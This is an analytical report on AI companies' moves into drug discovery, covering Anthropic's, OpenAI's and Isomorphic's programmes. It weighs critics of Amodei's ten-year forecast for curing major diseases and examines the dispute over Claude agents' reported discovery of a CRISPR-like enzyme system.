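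One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic also wants to find out how far Claude can direct robots through experiments with little human help. In August it had released the Model Hardware Standard, developed with HHMI, which gives AI models a common way to operate laboratory equipment. Deutscher explains that a single study may need several instruments working in a fixed order, and that researchers usually write the coordinating programs by hand. With the standard, a model can write those programs, run the machines, and notice and correct errors. Kauderer-Abrams said this kind of automation was still at a very early stage.

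### Anthropic's own drug programmes

Anthropic does develop drugs, regardless of the laboratory's purpose. At the June launch of Claude Science, Kauderer-Abrams announced that the company would begin preclinical work on neglected diseases, which he described as outside the scope of traditional drug companies (Cyprus Mail, 2026). He did not say what Anthropic would do with a promising drug. Buntz thought at the time that Anthropic was not really a drug developer and was trying to look like one to its customers.

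In July Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a start-up with two possible drugs for rare childhood muscular dystrophies, and announced the purchase in late October without giving a price. Mithril's founder, Cody Tranbarger, was its only full-time employee. But the company also had money from the venture firm Atlas Venture, part-time scientific advisers and 11 outside laboratories that did the experiments, according to the Chinese news report *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (凤凰网, 2026). Mithril used Claude to help sort out contracts, keep track of the laboratories, organise data, plan experiments and draft emails.

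Both diseases break the connection between muscle cells and the tissue around them, so the muscles weaken and tear. Mithril's drug is a bispecific antibody, which can attach to two different things. One end holds the muscle cell and the other holds the surrounding tissue, which restores the link. For one of the diseases, Tranbarger went from the idea to encouraging results in mice in under 18 months, though most drugs still look good at that stage.

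Anthropic expects to be ready for human trials no earlier than the end of 2028. That is about 26 months after the October announcement, not much less than the 31 months Sertkaya and colleagues give for the whole preclinical stage of an average drug. If human testing and review then take seven years, as in their averages, approval would come around the end of 2035, a year before the deadline in Amodei's investor video. If clinical development alone takes the ten years that IQVIA reports, approval would come after that deadline. Trials for rare diseases are often smaller than average, which could save time, but patients are also harder to find. This timeline is for a drug that Anthropic already owns and that would treat a small number of children. Anthropic has announced no drug of its own for cancer or Alzheimer's.

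### OpenAI and its foundation

OpenAI has taken a somewhat different route by introducing a model made for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026. According to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026), the model builds on OpenAI's general-purpose technology, with further training in genomics, medicinal chemistry and protein engineering. In June OpenAI updated it, connected it to more than 50 public databases, and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, though still as a research preview. Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute were among the first users.

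It isn't obvious how much the specialisation adds. On OpenAI's own test of medicinal chemistry, GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5% and the general model GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%. The clearer gain was in cost, because GPT-Rosalind used 31% less text on long genomics problems. Anthropic has bet that a general model with good scientific tools will be enough, and scores this close give little reason to think it is wrong.

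On 20 October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose AI agents help drug companies manage development by monitoring studies, tracking timelines and looking for likely delays. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, reports that OpenAI will fold the team and its software into Rosalind, and that the companies did not disclose the terms. Orchestra works on a different part of the problem from most AI tools. An agent that shortened the gaps between trials, which IQVIA found to be growing, would save time even without any biological knowledge.

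The grants come from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. It began AI for Alzheimer's in April 2026, as the first programme in its work on curing diseases. The second, Public Data for Health, started on 15 September with more than $125 million in grants to universities and non-profits. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, give three examples:

- OpenADMET will collect data on how the body absorbs and distributes drugs, and hold open competitions to predict it.
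- CTD Commons will try to obtain and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which companies normally keep to themselves.
- The University of North Carolina will measure which targets appear on the surface of hundreds of tumours, and how strongly patients' immune systems react to them, to help design personal cancer vaccines.

Everyone will be able to use the results, including OpenAI's competitors. Better data should make OpenAI's models more useful in biology, but the foundation cannot easily keep that advantage for the company.

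In October 2025 the foundation promised a combined $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI, but did not say how quickly it would spend the money. The data grants are about half of one per cent of that amount.

### Google's Isomorphic Labs

Alphabet, Google's parent company, founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to develop drugs using the methods behind AlphaFold. Of the businesses described here, Isomorphic depends most directly on whether its molecules work in patients. In March 2025 it announced its first outside funding, a $600 million round led by Thrive Capital.

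Isomorphic's first two large partners were Eli Lilly and Novartis, which signed agreements in January 2024 and together paid $82.5 million upfront. Most of the widely reported total of nearly $3 billion is due only if the drugs pass certain stages. Isomorphic also works on its own drugs, mainly for cancer and immune disease.

Hassabis had hoped to have an Isomorphic drug in human trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 the company moved that goal to the end of 2026. Reuters, writing about Anthropic's laboratory that September, described Isomorphic as having worked for years to reach the clinic. A one-year delay is ordinary in drug development, but it is a useful comparison for the newer entrants because Isomorphic has had five years, Google's computing power and the AlphaFold team's experience.

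### Start-ups founded by former staff

Some of the people who ran these efforts have left to start companies. Kevin Weil led OpenAI's science unit until April 2026. On 22 October he launched Warp Sciences with $215 million from investors, at a valuation of $865 million. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, invested personally. *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the plan.

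Warp will make the hundreds or thousands of variants that chemists test when they are improving a promising molecule, but it will not look for drugs itself. American companies often send that work to China, especially to WuXi AppTec, because it is cheaper and faster there. Warp wants to do it in the United States in a fully automated laboratory. It has about 20 staff and has already bought robotic arms. Its chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves to record their skilled hand movements, and Warp will use the recordings to train models.

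A second case is much less certain. In July TechCrunch reported that Miles Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was leaving to found a drug-discovery company and was in talks to raise about $200 million at a $2 billion valuation. Wang disputed the figures and the description of the company but offered no alternatives (Dina, 2026, *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*). Two of TechCrunch's sources thought the company might look for new uses for approved drugs and for drugs that had failed in trials. Such drugs would reach patients quickly because early safety testing is already done, although someone would still have to show that they work against the new disease.

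### Why software companies want laboratories

An AI model that writes a computer program can test it within seconds by running it. When a model proposes a protein binder, somebody has to make the protein, mix it with the target and measure whether the two stick together. Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's sales to health care and life science companies, said at the company's June event that research stalls at this point, where work passes between the computer and the laboratory.

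Anthropic uses several outside laboratories for measurement. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the company also has its own laboratory because some experiments go much faster in-house and it wants first-hand experience of biology.

The results can also be used to train models. Weil argues that AI has so far changed chemistry less than software and mathematics because chemistry depends on experiments, and "the models need to see that data". Published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical detail, such as how a chemist rescues a reaction that is going wrong. A company with its own laboratory can record all of this, and competitors cannot download the data. According to SynBioBeta's account of the May conference, the tenfold acceleration Anthropic hopes for may depend on models learning from new experiments as well as from existing knowledge.

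Anthropic says its drug programmes have a similar purpose. It wants to see where development slows down, and says the best way is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*). Pharmaceutical Technology also reports that the company started its internal programme to learn how to build better tools for drug makers.

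These laboratories also suggest that the companies do not expect to work out biology by reasoning alone, which bears on the argument over whether biology needs more intelligence or more data. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters that the final test still happens in real laboratory work and will for a while.

### How they expect to make money

For now, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly sell tools. Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie use Claude, according to BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch*. Bristol Myers Squibb screens every conventional small-molecule drug candidate with AI before it reaches a wet lab, and wants AI to cut its development times by 30%, its chief executive told MedCity News (2026). A seller of tools gets paid now rather than in the 2030s, whether or not the drug works.

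Customers can use several suppliers, which is the weakness of this business. Novo Nordisk and the Allen Institute each work with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Novartis's chief executive, Vas Narasimhan, sits on Anthropic's board, but Novartis is also one of Isomorphic's partners.

Owning drugs is much riskier but can bring in much more money, since a successful drug can earn billions of dollars a year but more than nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Isomorphic has accepted that risk for its own drugs and shares it with partners on the rest. Anthropic has not said how it would make money from Mithril's drugs. Deutscher guesses that it may license its discoveries to drug companies, which would then pay for the later trials. That would fit Anthropic's statement that it does not compete with drug companies. Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen neglected diseases for the profit, because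 large companies usually neglect a disease when its patients are too few or too poor to repay the cost of a drug. Buntz reports that Anthropic presented the programme as a way to gain experience and credibility with the companies that buy its software.

The two businesses can conflict. Reuters' sources said Anthropic has a trust problem, because customers may fear that a company with its own drug programmes will learn from theirs. A drug maker's unpublished data on its targets and failed molecules are among its most valuable secrets, and they are also what makes an AI tool useful to it. Working only on diseases its customers don't want to pursue reduces the conflict, but it would return if Anthropic moved into cancer or Alzheimer's, the diseases it talks about most.

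### Motives

Kauderer-Abrams says the life sciences are by far the biggest opportunity for AI to benefit the world, and that this motivates all of the work. Amodei has a personal reason, the death of his father. One of the people who spoke to Reuters said Anthropic wants to make progress against neglected diseases before its staff and the public stop believing that AI's benefits justify the loss of jobs and possibly of lives.

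This account comes from one anonymous source, but it agrees with Amodei's August remark about winning over sceptics by curing cancer. Mills thinks both companies want to be able to say they were responsible for such a cure, and adds that, as they sell shares to the public, investors want to know how far the businesses can grow beyond programming. A company can have all of these motives at once, and each is a reason to support the same laboratories. Their effects on publicity differ, because a company that needs to show the public results soon has a reason to announce them early and describe them generously.

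### How large the sums are

| Date | Who | What | Sum | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Isomorphic Labs | Money from investors | $600 million | The company |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Purchase of Coefficient Bio | About $400 million in shares | Press reports; Anthropic confirms only the purchase |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Purchase of Mithril Medicine | Undisclosed | n/a |
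| July 2026 | Miles Wang's start-up | Possible money from investors | About $200 million | Press reports; Wang disputes it |
| September 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | Grants for public data | More than $125 million | The foundation |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Purchase of Orchestra Bio | Undisclosed | n/a |
| October 2026 | Warp Sciences | Money from investors | $215 million | The company, through press reports |

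These are small sums for the drug industry. Merck, one of the largest drug makers, spent about $17.9 billion on research and development in 2024. The Coefficient purchase and the OpenAI Foundation's data grants together come to about $525 million, or 11 days of that spending. Deloitte estimates that a large company spends $2.67 billion to get one drug approved, five times the combined total of the purchase and grants. Eli Lilly alone agreed in the spring of 2026 to pay up to $2.75 billion in an expanded deal with Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, though, as with Isomorphic, that is a maximum and the actual payments could be lower.

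These sums are even smaller compared with what AI companies spend on computing. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was about $91 billion, most of it for servers and data centres, so $525 million would have covered about two days of that spending. Coefficient's reported price is 0.6% of the $64 billion Anthropic aimed to raise in its share sale.

The comparison leaves out Anthropic's spending on its laboratory and biologists, which is not public, though Kauderer-Abrams says the life sciences are already one of the company's largest areas of investment. Preclinical work is also cheap by these companies' standards. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that an average project costs $11.8 million in cash, so Anthropic could run 30 of them for less than it reportedly paid for Coefficient.

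Amodei could fairly object that this count should include the billions spent on training Claude. If cures will come from a general-purpose AI that does everything a biologist can do, that spending is the main investment in biology and the laboratory is a minor addition. This argument is consistent with his essay. But training spending doesn't pay for clinical trials, the largest cash cost of getting a drug approved, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that it will fund a large one.

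## The critics' case for slower, incremental progress

Most prominent critics of the ten-year promise think AI has some use in medicine. Many of them use it, invest in it or write in its favour, and object only to the timetable. Others also object to the motive, saying AI companies promise cures because it helps them raise money. People often make both complaints at once, but each needs its own evidence, because the companies could have entirely selfish motives and still be right about the dates.

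### The reaction to Amodei's video

A clip of Amodei predicting that four major diseases would soon be "relics of the past" drew more than two million views on X after 10 November 2026. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in health care, replied within five hours. He called the goal unattainable and said curing all these diseases in ten years was "impossible", but he was very optimistic about what AI would do for health. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said the same about curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness.

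The next day Meg Tirrell, a medical journalist, posted the quotation and asked people in biology what they thought. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, gathered many of the answers in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026). Rod Wong, a doctor who calls himself an "AI bull", expected much shorter timelines but listed steps that nobody may skip, including mouse experiments, manufacturing and meetings with the FDA. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer company, noted that a drug entering trials today will reach patients in the 2030s. He thought a realistic goal was to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease people live with, like HIV.

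David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug maker Eli Lilly, also answered Tirrell. He wrote that such a result would be amazing but was "not likely". He called the map of biology "still largely a blank page" and proof from randomised trials in people "the long pole in the tent", meaning the part that delays the rest. He is excited about AI but expects progress to be "steady and incremental". IT之家's *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症”* (2026), a Chinese report of the post, adds that a company that finds a candidate drug faster cannot necessarily prove it safe and effective any faster.

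Other replies were rude. Megan Fritts, a philosophy professor, called Amodei and his peers cult leaders. Rami Elghandour, a biotech executive, said that making such a claim in a pitch to investors reeked "of desperation", according to TechSpot. The trade press was more polite but also unconvinced. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum welcomed the year's surge of investment in AI but said that curing most diseases within ten years is "just not going to happen".

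Marcus chose the replies he published, and people who answer a viral clip are not a fair sample of biologists. The reaction is worth taking seriously mainly because several of the critics, including Topol, Wong and Ricks, are enthusiastic about AI and had no obvious reason to play it down.

### Critics who welcome AI but reject the timetable

Ricks had given longer versions of his view before the video. In an interview on the podcast *Cheeky Pint*, he said people may know only about 10% of biology, according to DeepTech深科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长，人类可能只掌握10%的生物学知识* (2026). Nobody can measure how much of biology is still unknown, so the number is best read as a figure of speech.

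In March, Fortune (2026) reported another, weaker argument from Ricks, that general AI models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions because their makers train them on human language. He was judging the models of early 2026, which lacked the specialised tools that Claude Science now gives them. Better models don't weaken his November argument in the same way, because they would not by themselves shorten a randomised trial.

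Ricks has interests on both sides. Lilly would lose some of its importance if a software company could produce cures without it, but it is also investing heavily in AI. The chip maker Nvidia says that it and Lilly plan to invest up to $1 billion over five years in a joint laboratory. Lilly may also pay Insilico Medicine $2.75 billion, but only $115 million of that, about 4%, is upfront, Kim and Mueller report in the newsletter Tech Brew. Lilly will pay the rest only if the drugs pass later milestones, as a buyer would if it thought AI was useful but expected most of the drugs to fail.

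Topol is an even friendlier critic. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*, published in August 2026, describes him as a self-declared superfan of Demis Hassabis, who endorsed Topol's book *Super Agers*. The article's headline shows that scientists were already disputing AI leaders' medical promises three months before the video.

In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), Topol writes that AI's greatest contribution to medicine so far is more accurate reading of medical images, which randomised trials have confirmed. He hopes it will next relieve doctors of paperwork and give them more time with patients. Both would improve care without producing a new drug. His November post called the ten-year goal impossible but gave no reasons. It is therefore only an expert's opinion, and his expertise is in patient care more than drug development.

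Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing, told Bloomberg that "we're not going to be able to simulate our way" to understanding the human body (*Why AI Hasn't Cured Anything...Yet, According to Jennifer Doudna*, published 24 June 2026). She said that the longer she works in biology, the more its complexity humbles her. She expects AI to make research more efficient if developers have more and better data to train it on. She also said that her own laboratory had not seen chatbots innovate.

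The "blank page" includes even bacteria. According to the interview, scientists do not know the function of about 40% of the genes in a typical bacterial cell. A bacterium has a few thousand genes and no organs, so it should be far easier to understand than a person with Alzheimer's.

A great discovery can be many years away from a treatment. Doudna and her colleagues published the CRISPR method, one of Amodei's examples of such a discovery, in 2012, and regulators first approved a medicine based on it, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023. Doudna says there is still "a big gap" between laboratory findings and benefits for patients. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby known as KJ the first CRISPR treatment made for a single person, which cost around $800,000.

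KJ's doctors designed, tested and gave his treatment within months of his diagnosis, so optimists can cite his case too. But the doctors knew from the start which faulty gene was making him ill. His case shows how fast medicine can move when doctors know the cause of a disease, which they don't for most patients with common diseases.

Doudna has a stake in laboratory biology. Her institute has produced 31 companies worth a combined $9 billion, and it gains when investors and governments think experiments matter. But she is not pessimistic about cures. Scribe Therapeutics, which she co-founded, raised $128.7 million from the stock market this year to try to prevent heart disease with CRISPR.

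### What drug hunters say

People who discover drugs tend to argue from their own failures. Kazimi (2026), in *Evolving Drug Discovery*, retells an exchange between Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, and Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes the blog In the Pipeline. Grove thought drug discovery should copy the chip industry's rapid progress. Lowe answered that engineers built chips from the ground up and understand their rules, while the body evolved over billions of years and nobody knows its rules.

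Lowe was responding to Grove, who died in 2016, years before ChatGPT and Claude were released. His argument is about biology, and it applies however much computing power is available. Engineers can consult the design of a chip that fails, but when a drug fails in Phase 2, its makers often cannot tell whether they chose the wrong target, dose or patients, and faster chemistry would not help them find out.

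David Shaywitz, a physician who writes about the drug industry, develops this point in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026). He and his co-authors, led by Andreas Bender, modelled the effect of equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage of drug development. Raising the success rate in human trials, especially in Phase 2, helped most. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules, because well-labelled data is plentiful there. Shaywitz compares this to a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there.

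He also explains why the more useful problems are much harder. AI does best with many relevant observations, a clear goal, and quick, cheap and reliable feedback. Predicting a protein's shape met these conditions, but predicting whether a drug will help a patient meets none of them very well. A result from one type of cell, at one dose, may be a poor guide to the drug's effect in a person, and two laboratories can get different results from what looks like the same experiment.

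History partly supports this caution. Shaywitz points out that genomics, recombinant proteins and high-speed screening were all real advances, but that none clearly made the industry more productive overall. An optimist could answer that drug makers used up the easiest targets first, so productivity might have fallen even further without the new tools. Amodei would add that he expects AI to do the scientist's job rather than be another tool for scientists to use.

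Abbas Kazimi, who retold Lowe's story, runs the drug-discovery company Nimbus Therapeutics and uses AI every day. To fix a possible heart-safety problem, his team needed a model that predicts a chemical property of its compounds, and built one in nine days. AI agents rewrote a large piece of software in about a week, which might once have taken months.

But Kazimi says that discovery takes up only about the first four years of a process that lasts a decade or more. If the whole process takes 12 years, using AI to make discovery ten times as fast would cut the total to 8.4 years, and making it a thousand times as fast would save less than five months more. Kazimi concludes that choosing better molecules may matter more than finding them sooner. Kazimi's company sells its judgement, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with what Shaywitz and his co-authors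 found.

### The argument the critics share

The critics rarely set out their whole argument, but it has four premises:

- Researchers do not understand most diseases well enough to know which target to act on.
- The data that could tell them come from living cells, animals and people, and are slow to gather.
- Only trials in people can prove that a drug works, and those are slow too.
- AI mainly speeds up the early work, which leaves the other three problems in place.

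If all four are true, AI will bring better drugs somewhat sooner, but it will not end the major diseases within a decade. Individual critics rely on different parts of the argument:

| Critic | Premises the critic relies on |
|---|---|
| Ricks | Unknown causes; slow proof in people |
| Doudna | Unknown causes; too little good data; testing that nobody can avoid |
| Lowe | Unknown causes, because nobody designed the body |
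| Shaywitz | Unknown causes; misleading data; AI aimed at the early stages |
| Kazimi | AI speeds up only the first few years |
| Marcus | Too little data; slow proof in people |
| Topol | None stated |

Marcus takes both his premises from scientists he quotes, including Rich Law, who says that data exist for less than 1% of biology and that a drug needs five to eight years in the clinic. Marcus adds that cancer is many diseases, so no single discovery would end it.

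The premise about unknown causes does not apply equally to every disease. Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis each come from a single molecular fault, and that AI handles molecular problems best. Most cancers are much harder. Cancer has no equivalent of the public store of protein structures that AlphaFold learned from, and some of the missing data has to be "grown, imperfectly, at the pace of natural aging". The critics' case is stronger still for mental illness, where researchers disagree even about what they are looking for.

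The critics' case is weaker for heart disease. Doctors know that high cholesterol and high blood pressure cause heart attacks, and cheap drugs treat both. Heart disease is still the world's leading cause of death, partly because many people never get the drugs or stop taking them. This problem makes the ten-year promise harder to keep, but most of these critics leave it out.

### How the optimists reply

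One reply is that experts have often underestimated what AI can work out. Before Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, many specialists thought such a win was about ten years away. Doudna's remark about chatbots that don't innovate may also prove wrong.

The comparison with AlphaGo is a good answer to the claim that AI cannot find the causes of disease, since finding them may turn out to be largely a matter of intelligence. But it is a poor answer to the claim that trials are slow, because AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself and get each result immediately, while researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait to see who develops the disease.

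AI experts have also overestimated AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ them ten years later. In a more recent survey, most experts expected slower progress than the heads of the AI laboratories do, according to *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, an essay by a woman who advised the survey and has a genetic mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer.

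The companies also reply that they already accept much of what the critics say. Anthropic's head of life sciences has said that the final test happens in the laboratory, and Anthropic wrote in October that it had learned from working with drug companies how it needs to improve Claude. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Max Jaderberg, the president of Isomorphic Labs, calling real laboratory work "humbling".

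The dispute is mostly about whether AI will keep helping mainly with the early work. Critics usually have today's tools in mind, while Amodei's 2024 essay is about a future virtual biologist. Critics understandably missed this distinction in November, because Amodei left it out of the passage that caused the argument.

Some drug makers are more hopeful than Ricks. According to The Decoder, Novartis's Vas Narasimhan, who sits on Anthropic's board, says new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. Fiona Marshall, who leads biomedical research at Novartis, told Fortune that AI might eventually take five years off discovery, but that no algorithm could replace safety trials in people.

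The improvement Narasimhan forecasts would be remarkable, but it falls far short of what Amodei forecasts. If it came true for every drug that companies start developing from now on, the first approvals would come around 2034, two or three years before Amodei's deadline. The FDA approves roughly 50 new drugs a year, so doubling the success rate would mean about 100 a year, or 200 to 300 from these projects before the deadline. Those drugs would be spread across all of medicine, and about five in six of the drugs tested would still fail.

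The example also shows a weakness in the critics' position. Ricks's claim of "steady and incremental" progress is much harder to prove wrong than Amodei's prediction, because Ricks does not say how fast that progress would be. He could use those words for anything from the present pace to something like Narasimhan's forecast.

### The charge that the promises serve fundraising

Marcus goes further than the scientists he quotes. He had just published an essay on why he wouldn't buy Anthropic's shares when the video appeared, and he wrote that the video gave everyone a reason to run away. In his view, Amodei was trying to sell a company by making promises that people in the field know to be false.

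Some evidence points to a financial motive. In August, Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic was using talk of a bigger push into health care and biology to reassure investors before it sold shares. Constantin wrote the same month that the company's expected price rested almost entirely on what its technology would do in the future, and a promise to end four of the world's most feared diseases helps to justify such a price.

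The most telling evidence comes from Anthropic itself, whose prospectus discussed cures without giving a date, though Amodei gave a ten-year figure in a video two weeks later. Companies always word a prospectus more carefully than a pitch, but if Anthropic regarded that figure as a sober estimate, it could have included it in both.

The promises may also be meant to improve the companies' public image. Lloyd Price, who advises on the sale of digital health companies, told Axios that the move into health was "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play" by companies that people blame for using up resources. This may not work, even if the companies deliver cures. When Amodei said in August that the way to win people over was to actually cure cancer, an OpenAI employee replied that drug companies produce medical advances all the time and are still among the least trusted businesses.

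Some radiologists made the same charge in response to Amodei's remarks about their profession. Stempniak's *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO's recent comments about the specialty* quotes Viraj Shah, who works in India: "The customer of these AI companies is the investor." On a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against harmful technology, Emilia Javorsky asked whether a race to build superintelligence was the best use of money meant to save people from cancer. Her question applies even if the companies' promises are sincere, because those promises could still draw money away from cancer research that would do more good.

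None of this shows that the forecast is wrong, since people can profit from saying what they believe. The critics have motives too, so dismissing forecasts for self-interest would leave few on either side. Marcus has built much of his reputation on doubting the AI industry, and Javorsky's employer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against the race to superintelligence.

Investors do not seem to have minded the mockery. Nine days after the video came out, Anthropic's shares began trading in what Singh calls an $81 billion debut. Most buyers were probably attracted by its sales of AI to businesses, so the debut is weak evidence of whether they believed in the cures.

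### The comparison with Theranos

Several people who answered the video compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist, posted a parody of Holmes's sales pitch: "We can test for every disease on earth with a single drop of blood". The journalist Charlotte Alter seriously asked how Amodei differed from Holmes. In her view, both said "can" when they meant something might be possible one day.

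Holmes, however, made claims about a machine that already existed. She said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. It could run only a few, often badly, and Theranos secretly did most of its testing on other companies' equipment. Patients received unreliable results. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors by lying about what her company could do at the time.

Amodei was predicting what will happen within ten years, not claiming that Claude has already cured anyone, and in August he admitted that AI companies had not yet delivered on their promises. Anthropic also has a product that works, and its revenue passed $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). Customers can check its founders' claim to investors that Claude can cut the writing of clinical trial reports "from months to minutes".

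A forecast can mislead people even when the speaker believes it. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that investors may sue over a sincere opinion in a company's offering documents if the company left out important facts about the basis for that opinion. Someone who saw only the clip would not know that the 2024 forecast depended on powerful AI arriving first, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out two days after the video. But anyone can read the essay for free, whereas Holmes hid the truth about her machines.

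The comparison therefore fails as an accusation of fraud. It works better as a warning that investors can become so attached to a medical promise that they stop asking for proof. Nobody can check a forecast for 2036 yet, but scientists can check Anthropic's claims about its existing results, starting with its enzyme system.

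## Anthropic's enzyme finding and the dispute over what counts as a discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system, with a CRISPR-like layout, in viruses that infect bacteria. It was the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Within days, biologists were disputing whether the system was new, how much human help Claude had needed, and whether the finding counted as a discovery. The case is the clearest test so far of the charge that AI companies oversell their results, because Anthropic also published a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) that anyone can compare with the announcement.

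### Reverse transcriptases and CRISPR

Cells normally copy the DNA of a gene into RNA, a closely related molecule, and use the RNA to build a protein. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. HIV needs one to insert its genes into human cells. Laboratories use these enzymes to turn RNA into DNA, which is easier to read, and PCR tests for Covid depended on them. Bacteria have many kinds, some of which protect them against phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

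CRISPR also protects bacteria against phages, but by a different method. A bacterium stores short pieces of DNA from earlier invaders in a row called an array, with the same sequence repeated between them. The cell copies the array into RNA and cuts the RNA into pieces, each matching one invader. If that invader returns, the matching piece recognises its genetic code and triggers a Cas enzyme, which often cuts the invader up, as Rockefeller University's *Researchers find CRISPR is capable of even more than we thought* explains.

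Gene editing uses that last step. Researchers make an RNA that matches part of a human gene, and the Cas enzyme cuts the gene there. An unfamiliar array next to an enzyme's gene is therefore interesting, because it might hold another set of guides. But repetitive DNA is common and arises in many ways, so the array might have nothing to do with guides.

### How Claude's agents found the repeats

Biologists have searched DNA databases by computer for decades, usually deciding in advance what to look for. According to MIT News, one such search by the team of Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT, started from the part of the Cas9 protein that holds its RNA guide.

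*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), the preprint behind the announcement, argues that this method misses anything unusual that nobody thought to specify. An expert reading the raw sequence might notice it, but the databases hold billions of proteins and double in size every four years. The six researchers, all at Anthropic, wanted to know whether an AI model could read the sequences instead.

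Constantin (2026) describes the search in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. In a single research brief, the team instructed agents running on the model Claude Mythos 5 to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed the work, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input along the way.

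The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work alongside these enzymes, and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

The finding Anthropic announced came from a side line of inquiry. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), an agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye" and called the DNA "spectacular". The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions and filed its report.

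Anthropic named the system array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It has three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 DNA letters long. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. Anthropic acknowledges that other researchers had already identified the enzyme, but says Claude was apparently the first to notice the array and the partner gene. The arrays resemble CRISPR in their layout but lack the *cas* genes that accompany it.

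### What Anthropic's scientists tested, and what nobody has shown

People did all the laboratory work and found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs, as a CRISPR array does. Constantin reports that in data other researchers had already published on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, up to 8% of the viral RNA came from the array 15 minutes after infection. Making that much useless RNA would bring a virus little benefit, so the array probably has a function.

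Its function is unknown. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the team's admissions in the preprint that they "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active" and that the system's use to the phage is "currently unknown". The team also has not shown that the enzyme acts on the short RNAs, or what the partner gene does. There is no evidence that ART can edit genes, and nobody has proposed a specific medical use for it.

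Anthropic argues for studying ART further by analogy with the few known systems that have the same combination of features, all of which can cut, copy or paste DNA. The analogy is a good reason to do the experiments, but so few examples cannot establish what ART does.

Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), opens with three more comparisons. Restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences, launched the biotechnology industry. Taq polymerase, from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring, made PCR possible. CRISPR began as a strange repeat in bacterial DNA. All three started with somebody noticing something odd, but they are famous because they turned out to be useful. A fair comparison would include the many oddities that never proved useful.

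### Harrington's objection

The most widely shared criticism was a post by the biologist Lucas Harrington, who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Eli Lilly's David Ricks endorsed the post. Harrington wants AI companies to set a high standard now for what they call a discovery, so that people will appreciate it when an AI does discover a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

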